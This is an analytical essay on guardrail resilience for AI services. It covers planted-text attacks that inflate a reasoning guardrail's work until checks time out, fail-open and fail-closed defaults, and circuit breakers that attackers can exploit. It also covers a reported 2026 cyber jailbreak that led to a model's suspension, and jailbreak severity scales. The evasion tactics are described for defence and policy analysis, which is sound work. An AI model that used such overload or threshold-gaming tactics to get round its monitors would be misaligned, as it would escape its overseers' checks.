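Providers need to test whether attackers can get harmless requests blocked, in addition to their existing tests of whether harmful ones get through. Zhang and colleagues call for testing safeguards this way. *Machine Against the RAG* similarly argues that existing measures of safety and trustworthiness for retrieval systems don't capture whether a planted document can make a system refuse.

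To measure how easily someone can cause a false positive, the provider could have testers add one document, email or web page to each of a few thousand harmless conversations and record the share that the classifier then blocks. The testers should improve their text over several rounds, as a real attacker would, because a fixed set of known texts would probably make the safeguard look better than it is.

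That number should appear beside the share of real jailbreaks that the safeguard misses. Otherwise, a developer could make the classifier harder to trigger simply by making it less sensitive. The defences that Zhang and colleagues tested did something close to this.

The same tests can measure what happens after the block, including how many later answers it affects, whether it adds a violation to the user's record and how much the user pays. A provider can improve all of these without changing the classifier. For example, if the provider removes the planted document from the conversation after one refusal, the next 14 questions can get normal answers.

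## What should happen when the guardrail is overloaded or fails?

An attacker can also deny service without causing false positives, by overloading the guardrail so that it can't return verdicts. If every request or action needs the guardrail's approval, none can proceed until it returns a verdict, even if the main model has spare capacity. The provider then has to decide what happens to requests that get no verdict.

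### How a few slow checks can stop a service

A simple classifier uses about the same amount of compute for every text of a given length. A guardrail built on a reasoning model writes an analysis before its verdict, and uses more compute the longer the analysis is. The analysis helps when the danger depends on context, for example when an agent is about to delete files that may be the user's only copy. But its length depends on the content being checked, so an attacker who writes that content can influence how much compute the guardrail uses.

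Suppose a guardrail can handle 100 ordinary checks a second and receives 50. Then an attack makes 2% of the requests take 60 times as much work to check as the rest. The guardrail now has to do 49 ordinary checks and one equal to 60 every second, so the load rises from 50% to 109% of capacity although the number of requests hasn't changed. The queue grows by nine checks' worth of work every second. After ten minutes, a new request has to wait 54 seconds, and after an hour it has to wait more than five minutes. The wait keeps growing until the attack stops.

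An attacker could fill this guardrail's spare capacity with 3,000 ordinary requests a minute or about 50 resource-intensive ones. A rate limit that counts requests would probably allow the 50, even if it stopped the 3,000.

Honest users suffer well before the guardrail reaches its capacity. If requests arrive at random and one machine checks them in order, the average wait is

W = λE[S²] / (2(1 − ρ))

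where λ is the number of requests per second, S is the time one check takes, E[S²] is the average of its square, and ρ is the load as a share of capacity. Without an attack, the average wait in the example is 5 milliseconds. If 1% of the checks cost 60 times as much, the load is only about 80%, but the average wait is 451 milliseconds, or 90 times as long. Squaring the times gives the few very long checks a large effect, because everything behind them has to wait. Real guardrails run on many machines, which shortens the waits, but a provider should still monitor delays as well as load.

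### Attacks that make a guardrail reason for longer

In June 2026, Zhou and colleagues showed in *From Shield to Target* that this kind of attack works on guardrails for AI agents. Their attacker plants text where an agent may read it, such as on a web page or in a public code repository. The attacker can't see the guardrail's weights or instructions, change its settings, choose the user's task or make the agent visit the page. The attack succeeds if it makes the guardrail do far more work than usual, even if the guardrail still correctly blocks the action.

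The researchers developed their texts against a small open model, TS-Guard-8B, and tried them on eight models acting as guardrails, including that one. The models wrote 13 to 63 times as much reasoning as they did for harmless text of the same length. The three closed models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash) wrote about 17 to 28 times as much. Six earlier attacks, designed to make ordinary chatbots write at length, increased Claude 3.5 Haiku's reasoning by at most 20%. Some of these models are old, and the researchers didn't test the guardrails in commercial agents such as Codex and Claude Code, whose outputs they couldn't see.

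They also tested four complete agent systems.

| Agent system | Kind of work | Guardrail | Effect of the planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Programming | The agent's own model rates the risk of each action | Up to 36 times as many reasoning tokens |
| LangGraph | Several agents sharing a task | NeMo Guardrails checks messages between agents | Up to 148 times the delay |
| BrowserGym | Online shopping | WebGuard checks each action in the browser | 28 times the delay on average, and 131 times in the worst task |
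| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | ShieldAgent checks each action three times | 14 times the delay |

The 148-fold delay came from a single check that took just over 12 minutes. On average, delays in that system grew by a factor of 1.6 to 10, depending on where the planted text entered. The averages better indicate a provider's total load, but the worst case matters more to the user waiting for it.

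The OSWorld result is weaker than it looks. ShieldAgent uses a model trained to give short verdicts, and Zhou and colleagues had to force it to keep writing past its normal stopping point. An attacker who can't change the guardrail's settings presumably couldn't do that, so the result is better evidence that short verdicts are a good defence than that ShieldAgent is vulnerable.

Planted text can also slow down agents that never read it. In one LangGraph test, four agents shared a guardrail that handled one check at a time. One agent's check of the planted text occupied the guardrail for more than 12 minutes. Agents doing harmless work waited 113 to 146 seconds, and the system's throughput fell by 23.3%. A large provider runs many checks in parallel, so one document would cause much less delay there. But a planted file can stay in a code repository until someone removes it, and slow down the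 agent of every developer who works on the project.

### What a hard limit does

A provider can relieve an overloaded guardrail by stopping any check that takes too long, but it must then either let the unchecked request through (fail-open) or block it (fail-closed). In the invented example, stopping each check after ten times the work of an ordinary one would cut the guardrail's load from 109% to 59% and leave one request a second without a verdict.

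Zhou and colleagues tried both on ten shopping tasks, with a limit of 30 seconds per check.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Checks that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Attack, fail-open | 6 of 10 | 17 |
| Attack, fail-closed | 3 of 10 | 34 |

Ten tasks are too few to show that the fail-open agent did better under attack than without one. Its behavior during checkout is more informative, because ten checks timed out in 11 steps and the agent entered payment details and submitted the order without a safety review. The user wanted that order, but the agent could also have followed a malicious instruction on the page without review. With the fail-closed default, the system blocked 34 of 55 actions, so the attacker had largely denied the service.

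Zhou and colleagues tried two other defences. A standard filter for prompt injection gave their texts less than a 0.1% probability of being an attack, because the texts read like normal language. More capable guardrail models didn't solve the problem either. The researchers argue that such models make it worse because they follow the planted text more faithfully, though their own results are mixed. In the shopping test, the text slowed the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 about 7-fold, but the less capable GPT-4o-mini 28-fold. They suggest training guardrails to resist such text, but leave that to further research.

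If a provider applies one default to every request when the guardrail is overloaded or fails, the attacker wins whether that default is to allow requests or block them. However, a provider can use different defaults for different requests.

### Defaults in deployed services

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a fail-open system. If the content filter for Azure OpenAI is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering, and the response includes an error message to indicate this. Microsoft advises customers to check for that message. An app that doesn't check will show its users unfiltered answers, although the model's own safety training still applies.

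OpenAI's Codex, by contrast, denies a risky action if the second agent responsible for approving or denying it times out, returns malformed output or hits an API error, according to Vaughan (2026) in *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts*. OpenAI's documentation for this reviewer, *Auto-review*, adds that Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the main agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

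Failing closed is less disruptive for Codex than it would be for a chatbot, because the reviewer checks only actions that would take the agent outside its sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network connections it can use. If the reviewer fails, the agent can still work inside the sandbox.

Denying every action during a failure would still block a lot of legitimate work. OpenAI reports that Auto-review approves around 99% of the actions it reviews. If those decisions are right, denying everything blocks about 99 acceptable actions for each dangerous one. By the formula in the second section, with p at 1%, blocking is worthwhile only if stopping a dangerous action does more than about 99 times as much good as blocking an acceptable one does harm. That ratio is plausible for deleting a company's database, but not for downloading a common software package.

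The 1% applies only to ordinary failures. An attacker can cause a timeout on purpose, so a missing verdict may be evidence of an attack. Suppose that 1,000 of a million requests are attacks, that 90% of the attacks make their check time out, and that 0.1% of the other requests do so by accident. About 900 of the 1,899 timeouts, or 47%, would then come from attacks. But if the whole guardrail is overloaded and requests time out in the queue, honest requests will time out about as often as attacks, and the provider can infer almost nothing from a timeout.

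The guardrail should record how much computation each check used separately from how long the request waited in the queue. The provider should treat a request as suspicious if its check used up the computation limit, but allow a retry if the check never started. Even a suspicious request may come from an honest user whose agent read a page planted by an attacker, so the provider should suspect the page before it suspects the account holder.

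### Between fail-open and fail-closed

A classifier that uses little compute can take over when the reasoning guardrail returns no verdict. Suppose the guardrail misses 5% of attacks, and the backup classifier misses 40% and wrongly blocks 2% of honest requests. The backup would block far fewer honest requests than a fail-closed default, which would block all of them. But an attacker who can overload the guardrail at will only has to get past the backup, and would probably succeed within two tries. The backup is therefore good enough for minor harms, but not for help with a biological weapon.

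When the guardrail hasn't returned a verdict, the provider can limit what an agent does. A shopping agent could keep searching and comparing prices but would have to wait for the verdict before paying. Codex has a read-only mode, which lets the agent look at files but not change them. Read-only operation can still leak private data, because requesting a web address can send that data to whoever runs the site, so the restriction should cover network requests too. Limiting actions also doesn't help when the danger is in a chatbot's answer. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is to send the request to a weaker model.

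The provider could instead ask a person to approve any action that can't be undone. Claude Code already falls back on human approval in its auto mode, which checks each tool call with a classifier. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic also says that sessions start in manual mode if auto mode isn't available.

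Anthropic's own study suggests that people are a poor substitute for a classifier. In it, 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands, one of which was clearly dangerous. Only 13.6% of them stopped it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The gap between the testers and the classifier is very large, though the testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic published the study to justify making auto mode the default.

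Sending every unchecked action to a person would also produce far too many prompts. OpenAI says that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than in manual mode. A developer who normally sees one prompt a day would see about 200 if the reviewer failed and people did all its work. Asking only about irreversible actions would reduce the number of prompts, and people may also think harder about larger decisions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of its permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were probably unhelpful rather than dangerous, so this is only weak evidence that people would catch a bad payment.

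Many irreversible actions can also wait. The system could hold a payment until the guardrail recovers, and ask a person only if the user can't wait that long.

### Matching the default to the harm

A provider could combine these options by deciding in advance what happens to each kind of request when the guardrail gives no verdict.

| Request without a verdict | Possible default |
|---|---|
| An ordinary question, far from any forbidden subject | Answer it, and check the answer later |
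| A question close to a dangerous subject | Send it to a weaker model with its own safeguards |
| An action the user can easily undo | Allow it after a cheap check, and save the earlier version |
| A payment, deletion or message to someone else | Hold it until the guardrail recovers or a person approves it |
| A request that could help with mass-casualty weapons | Block it |

The overloaded guardrail can't do this sorting itself. Fixed rules can sort an agent's actions by the tool it uses, because a tool's function doesn't depend on what the agent has read. Questions are harder to sort. A small classifier could sort them by subject, but attackers would try to disguise a dangerous question as an ordinary one and then overload the guardrail. The provider should therefore fail open only for questions that the classifier rates as clearly harmless, and check the answers soon afterwards. These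 checks come too late to block an answer, but they can reveal that someone is exploiting the default.

### Giving each customer separate capacity

Reserving guardrail capacity for each customer reduces the number of customers an attack can affect. In the invented example, suppose the capacity is divided equally among ten customers, so that each has capacity for ten checks a second and sends five requests. If one customer receives all the requests that take unusually long to check, at one a second, its load is 64 checks' worth of work against a capacity of ten. That customer's service stops, but the other nine stay at 50% load. With shared capacity, all ten would wait in the same growing queue.

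Fixed shares waste capacity, though. A customer who launched a product and sent 15 legitimate requests a second would run out of checks while half of the guardrail's capacity went unused. The provider could let customers borrow unused capacity if it can stop checks running on that capacity when the customer who lent it needs it back. The provider should measure shares in computing work, because a share measured in requests would still allow a few that need a lot of computation.

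An attacker with 100 accounts could also claim 100 shares. To protect established customers, the provider could put all new accounts in one pool until they have built up a history. Honest newcomers would then have to share capacity with the people most likely to be attackers.

### When the fallback fails too

A fallback takes on extra work just when the system is busiest. Anthropic's API returns the original refusal if the fallback model is rate limited or overloaded. Suppose a developer sends 10,000 requests a minute, of which the classifiers normally block 2%, and sets the fallback model's limit at 600 requests a minute, three times the usual 200. If the provider tightens its classifiers during an attack and they block 10%, the fallback model gets 1,000 requests a minute and 400 of them end in refusals.

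The fallback model's limit can also be too low if it is set by the number of expected refusals, as Anthropic advises, because sticky routing keeps a conversation on the weaker model after a fallback. If 200 conversations a minute fall back and users send five more questions in each within the hour, the weaker model has to handle 1,200 requests a minute.

Anthropic's fallback applies only when a safety classifier refuses a request. If the requested model is overloaded or returns a server error, the API returns that error without trying another model. Developers who want protection from outages have to build it separately.

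Retries can make any of these failures worse. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in its guide to running reliable services, gives the example of a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, the senders try again a second later, and the server now receives 10,200. Retries keep growing, and the server may eventually crash, which shifts its load to other servers. Google recommends random, increasing waits between retries and a limit on their total number, such as 60 a minute for each server process.

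When a guardrail denies an action, an agent often retries by looking for another way to do the job, and the new action may need another check. A fail-closed default can therefore add to the load that caused the failure.

### Borrowing from reliability engineering

Engineers often use a circuit breaker to stop this kind of loop. The software stops sending requests to a failing service for a while, then sends a few to see whether it has recovered. OpenAI uses the same name for a Codex rule that interrupts the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. This breaker reacts to denials rather than to failures of the reviewer, but it also keeps one agent from triggering endless checks.

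Load shedding means turning some requests away before a server is overloaded, so that it can still serve the rest. Google advises doing this early and with little computation, and keeping queues short. In its example, a server takes 100 milliseconds to process a request, and its queue holds ten times as many requests as it can process at once. When the queue is full, each request takes 1.1 seconds, most of it spent waiting. A provider may also have to shed much more than the excess. According to Google, if a service crashed at 11,000 requests a second and only a tenth of its servers were still healthy, it might not recover until traffic fell to about 1,000 requests a second.

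The guardrail in the invented example would have to shed about 8% of its work to get back within capacity. If it rejected requests at random, because it can't tell in advance which will take the most work, it would turn away about four a second, nearly all of them legitimate. If it instead stopped each check at ten times the normal work, only the one request a second that exceeds this limit would go without a verdict. A limit on each check should therefore come first, with load shedding as a backup in case the attacker sends more.

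Guardrails differ from ordinary servers in two ways. First, an overloaded search engine can search less of its index and return slightly worse results, which does little harm, but a guardrail that checks less may miss the attack that caused the overload. Second, turning away a check leaves the request that needed it unresolved. A circuit breaker can keep a guardrail from collapsing, but the provider still needs a default for requests that arrive while the breaker is open.

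The other difference is that most overloads of ordinary services are accidents, while an attacker can overload the guardrail deliberately, wait for the breaker to open, and then send the harmful request. If the provider publishes the exact conditions that trip the breaker, as OpenAI does for Codex, the attacker can also stay just below them. Publishing them is fairly safe if tripping the breaker makes the system more restrictive, as it does in Codex, but not if it switches the checks off.

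Google also warns that code that rarely runs often doesn't work, and recommends regularly running a few servers close to overload to test it. A provider could run a copy of its guardrail close to overload on a mix of stored attacks and harmless requests, then count how many attacks get through and how many harmless requests it blocks. The test should overload the fallback model at the same time, because a real surge could well overload both.

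## When should a jailbreak lead to the withdrawal of a whole model?

If nothing milder will contain a jailbreak, a provider can withdraw the model from everyone. This stops the attackers but also cuts off every honest customer. The best-known example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic suspended worldwide in June 2026, three days after releasing it.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A report by researchers at Amazon set off the suspension, not a detected campaign. But a successful campaign would also show that the safeguards can fail, and the provider or a government would have to decide how dangerous that is. A research report explains the technique but not how many people are using it, whereas with a campaign, the provider may have logs of the traffic before anyone understands the technique.

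| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department restricts foreign access to both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

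Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Mythos 5 was for defensive cybersecurity work by members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that Anthropic trusts.

The government acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export licence. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the use of export controls on AI models and access to them unprecedented.

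The order didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls for checking nationality.

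### Arguments for and against the order

The government cited national security. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the letter relied partly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one (S&P Global, 2026).

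There is a reasonable argument for acting that quickly. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only the safeguards kept those skills from Fable 5's users, and researchers at a major technology company had just bypassed them and obtained working exploit code. It would take time to find out whether the same method could unlock anything worse. Fable 5 was only three days old, so few customers can have come to depend on it, and the order still let them use Anthropic's older models.

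Anthropic's main argument against the order is that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, because weaker models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. One of those models, Kimi K2.7, has downloadable weights, so no provider or government could withdraw it. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's own centre for testing AI, examined its safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong.

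Neither point settles the matter. Anthropic didn't explain how much help it gave the weaker models, and a vulnerability is much easier to find if someone has already pointed to the right part of the code. Its tests also covered only what the Amazon researchers had obtained, while the government had reason to worry about what else people might obtain with the same method. We have CAISI's opinion secondhand, from Anthropic, and strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap.

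Outside observers have mostly agreed with Anthropic about the jailbreak's severity. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* calls it minor at most and the US response outsized, while acknowledging limited knowledge of the details. It also criticises Anthropic for trying to write rules the whole industry might have to follow. Barton-Cooper and Gleave refer to an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak".

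Fable 5 withstood FAR.AI's tests, published a month after the controls ended, much better than Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet the June order covered only Anthropic's models. The order may still have been consistent, because the danger of a jailbroken model depends on its abilities, and Fable 5 may have had more dangerous ones. The number of jailbreaks found is therefore a poor guide to which model to withdraw.

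### Anthropic's severity scale

Much of the June dispute was about the severity of the jailbreak, which the two sides had no common way to measure. In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with its Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

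An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results.

| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Results that existing scanners or models can match | Work at the level of an expert, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different attacks |
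| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | A single prompt |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | A technique that is already public |

The first axis, capability gain, depends on how much the model's output would help someone who knows cybersecurity, while the third, ease of weaponisation, depends on how skilled the attacker has to be with language models. A jailbreak that only an expert prompter could use might still produce something very dangerous. If the output is unreliable, the capability score falls, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the parts that work.

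If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, the assessor stops and rates it CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is. Based on Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would initially be rated CJS-0.

The total sets a minimum. An assessor may then raise the level but may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- the jailbreak produced something severe enough to need a response by itself, such as a serious unknown vulnerability in widely used software;
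- the provider has no way to fix the weakness soon;
- the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with another one.

This rule stops a provider from explaining away an embarrassing score. But the provider can still score the axes leniently, and it has the strongest reason to do so on capability gain, where a zero ends the assessment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that AI companies contest the severity of the jailbreaks that testers bring them. An independent assessor would make the rule much more convincing.

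### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability made public in December 2021 in a logging tool used by a huge number of Java programs. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find this vulnerability, then rates the jailbreak at different times.

In the two versions set in December 2021, no other tool or model can find Log4Shell, so the jailbreak gives attackers something new and gets a more serious rating. In the version set today, every scanner can detect the vulnerability, so the jailbreak adds no capability and the rating drops to CJS-0, although the model does the same thing in every version.

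A provider therefore has to rate a jailbreak against the tools available at the time, and rate it again as those tools improve. Scoring capability gain properly takes work during an emergency, because someone has to repeat what the jailbroken model did with other models, as Anthropic did over about two weeks in June. Capability gain is the axis that matters most, but it may be the last to get a reliable score.

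Because the baseline moves, careless providers can also lower the ratings of jailbreaks in other providers' models. Suppose a competitor releases a model with similar hacking skills and almost no safeguards. A jailbreak that exposes those skills in a well-defended model then adds little to what attackers can already do, so its rating falls. The lower rating correctly indicates that withdrawing the well-defended model would help less, but it would be badly misleading to treat it as a sign that the world has become safer.

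### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

By November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which closely resembles Anthropic's draft. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but the Tom's Hardware article *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* found no confirmation that the company helped write the Forum's version. The framework covers only cyber jailbreaks, so it wouldn't help a provider facing a campaign about biological weapons.

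| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Final rating | Five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |
| Calculation | Adds the scores for the four axes | Groups the axes into severity (capability gain and scope) and likelihood (ease of deployment and discovery), then adds the two |
| Highest capability score | 4, for expert-level output with severe consequences | 3, for attacks about as capable as those of the same model without safeguards |
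| Effect of capability gain on the rating | A zero ends the scoring | Acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores |

The ceiling could make a real difference to the rating of a jailbreak that is public, easy to use and broad, but only slightly better than existing tools. In Anthropic's draft, the first three traits all add to the jailbreak's total, but under the Forum's framework, the small capability gain limits how far they can raise the rating.

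According to Tom's Hardware, a jailbreak gets the Forum's top score for scope if it works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. It gets a zero for ease of discovery if finding it takes privileged access, specialised infrastructure or heavy spending on tokens. A well-funded automated campaign could afford that spending, so a low score for ease of discovery is less reassuring when the provider already knows it faces one.

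The Forum still expects providers to handle jailbreaks rated zero through their usual policies and security practices. In *Explained*, Kumari describes the ratings as a way to identify the most serious weaknesses and decide which to fix first. Neither press account mentions a required response or a deadline for any rating. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

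Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class of jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. Anthropic doesn't promise to withdraw the model even in such a case, and it sets no deadlines for less severe ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that companies set their own timelines for fixing jailbreaks and don't guarantee that they will act at all.

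### What a severity score leaves out

Both frameworks use ideas from software security, where teams have long scored the severity of flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a common scale is necessary for any security problem that nobody will ever fully solve, because organisations have to decide what to deal with first. But the right response depends on more than severity, so security teams also use Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree for choosing how urgently to act based on whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and how much damage would follow.

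A provider facing a live campaign similarly needs to know how many attempts are under way, how many attackers have a working jailbreak, how soon a fix will be ready, and how much harm an outage would do. Discoverability is related to the second, but it measures how easily attackers could get the technique rather than how many have it. In Anthropic's draft, the time to a fix is only a possible reason to raise the level. Neither framework includes the harm done by an outage.

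Suppose a campaign gets 100 harmful answers a day, and each does H units of harm beyond what the attackers could have done with other tools. Withdrawing the model would stop all 100 but do 50,000 units of harm a day to honest users. Sending every cyber request to a weaker model would stop 90 and do 1,000 units of harm a day to honest users. The table gives the harm prevented minus the harm to honest users.

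| Extra harm per answer (H) | Daily benefit of rerouting cyber requests | Daily benefit of withdrawing the model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3,500 | −45,000 |
| 1,000 | 89,000 | 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 899,000 | 950,000 |

In the middle row, rerouting is a better choice than withdrawal because it stops most of the same answers with a fiftieth of the loss. Withdrawal looks worthwhile there only when compared with doing nothing. It becomes better than rerouting only when H exceeds 4,900, the point at which stopping the last ten answers justifies losing another 49,000 units.

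If ten times as many attackers used the same jailbreak and got 1,000 harmful answers a day, the threshold would fall to 490, but the severity score would not change.

The time to a fix matters because withdrawal causes some losses that don't depend on how long it lasts. Customers have to move their software to another model, and some won't come back. Suppose these fixed losses come to 200,000 units. In the bottom row, withdrawal gains 51,000 units a day over rerouting, so the withdrawal would have to last about four days to make up for them. If a new classifier will be ready tomorrow, the provider should reroute cyber requests until then, even if the jailbreak is very dangerous.

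H counts only the extra harm, so it falls if attackers can get similar help elsewhere. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) points out that an attacker whom one model refuses can move to the next, and attackers can do the same when a model is withdrawn. If Anthropic's tests were right, H was close to zero in June, and suspending Fable 5 prevented almost no harm.

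### Deciding before the facts are in

Nobody knows H at the start, which is the harder problem. Suppose the jailbreak is either the very dangerous kind in the bottom row or one that adds nothing to existing tools. Ignoring the fixed costs, withdrawal is then better than rerouting only if the chance of the dangerous kind is above 49%.

This assumes that rerouting works. Rerouting relies on a classifier to recognise cyber requests, and a jailbreak that got past one classifier may well get past another. If rerouting stopped only half of the harmful answers, withdrawal would be the better choice at any chance above 9.8%. So the provider should test the jailbreak against rerouting before it withdraws the model. Once the provider has the technique, this test might take an hour or two, far less time than finding out how dangerous the jailbreak is.

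If a provider can see harmful answers but can't work out how the attackers are getting them, it can't test a measure narrower than withdrawal. Briefly suspending the model while staff study the logs is then easier to defend.

### Narrower steps

A provider can disable one capability and leave the rest of the model running, as Anthropic did with most of biology at Fable 5's launch. The equivalent in June would have been to send all cybersecurity work to Opus 4.8 until the new classifier was ready. Programmers would have lost some legitimate help, but the change would hardly have affected translators and lawyers.

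A provider can remove some capabilities without using a classifier. If an attack depends on the model running code or browsing the web on the provider's servers, the provider can switch those tools off for everyone, and no rewording of a request will restore them. This doesn't help when the attacker only needs the model to write code, since the attacker can run it elsewhere.

The other approach is to restrict who can use the model. Mythos 5 returned on 26 June for a set of approved US organisations, five days before Fable 5. It came back sooner, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government and Anthropic knew who would be using it. Verified access has the drawbacks described earlier for people who can't prove who they are, but an outage is worse for everyone, including them.

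Nationality is a poor test of who will misuse a model. Most foreign users of Fable 5 were honest, and an American could misuse it just as easily. The government used export law, which regulates where technology goes and who receives it, so its order divided users by nationality rather than by what they did with the model. A provider can base its own restrictions more closely on the evidence, for example by cutting off new accounts while letting established customers keep their access.

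A provider can take these steps in an emergency only if it has prepared them. Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality on 12 June because it hadn't built a way to do so. A provider with a switch for each major capability and an up-to-date list of verified customers can respond within minutes without withdrawing the model from everyone.

### Conditions for withdrawing a model

A jailbreak alone can't be enough reason to withdraw a model. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust, so a provider that withdrew a model after every jailbreak would soon have none to offer. Anyone who found a jailbreak could also use it to deny the service to every customer. Withdrawal makes sense when all of these conditions hold:

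- the jailbreak gives attackers seriously harmful help that they couldn't get from another model or tool;
- attackers are using it, or probably will before a fix is ready;
- the narrower steps have failed against it, or there is good reason to expect them to;
- the harm that withdrawal would prevent, beyond what those steps prevent, is greater than the harm of the outage.

For mass-casualty weapons, the second condition should be easy to meet, because a single success could be catastrophic and the provider might not notice it in time. Even then, blocking the whole subject may be enough, without withdrawing the model.

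By these conditions, the published evidence doesn't support the June suspension. The suspension fails the first condition if Anthropic's tests were sound, and blocking cyber requests looks like a plausible alternative under the third. The government may have had unpublished evidence, and it decided before those tests were complete. These reasons could justify a suspension of a few days, but they are weaker arguments for one of nearly three weeks.

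Whoever orders a withdrawal should state at the start what would end it, such as a classifier that stops the technique in an agreed share of tests. Otherwise, the provider doesn't know what to fix and customers can't tell whether to wait or move to another model. The provider can restore access in stages, as Anthropic did when it brought Fable 5 back on its own platforms before it returned to the cloud services that resell it.

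It is less clear who should decide. A provider loses money while its model is withdrawn, so it has reason to play down a jailbreak, while a government bears little of that cost and may be too cautious. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a legal process "grounded in technical facts". That process would have to work within hours to be useful against a live campaign. One option is to let the government immediately order a short suspension that lapses unless independent testers confirm that the jailbreak is severe.

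Testing models before release would mean fewer decisions about withdrawal have to be made in an emergency. After the suspension, Anthropic promised government evaluators expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models. If evaluators measure what a model can do without its safeguards, they will know the worst that a jailbreak could expose before anyone reports one.
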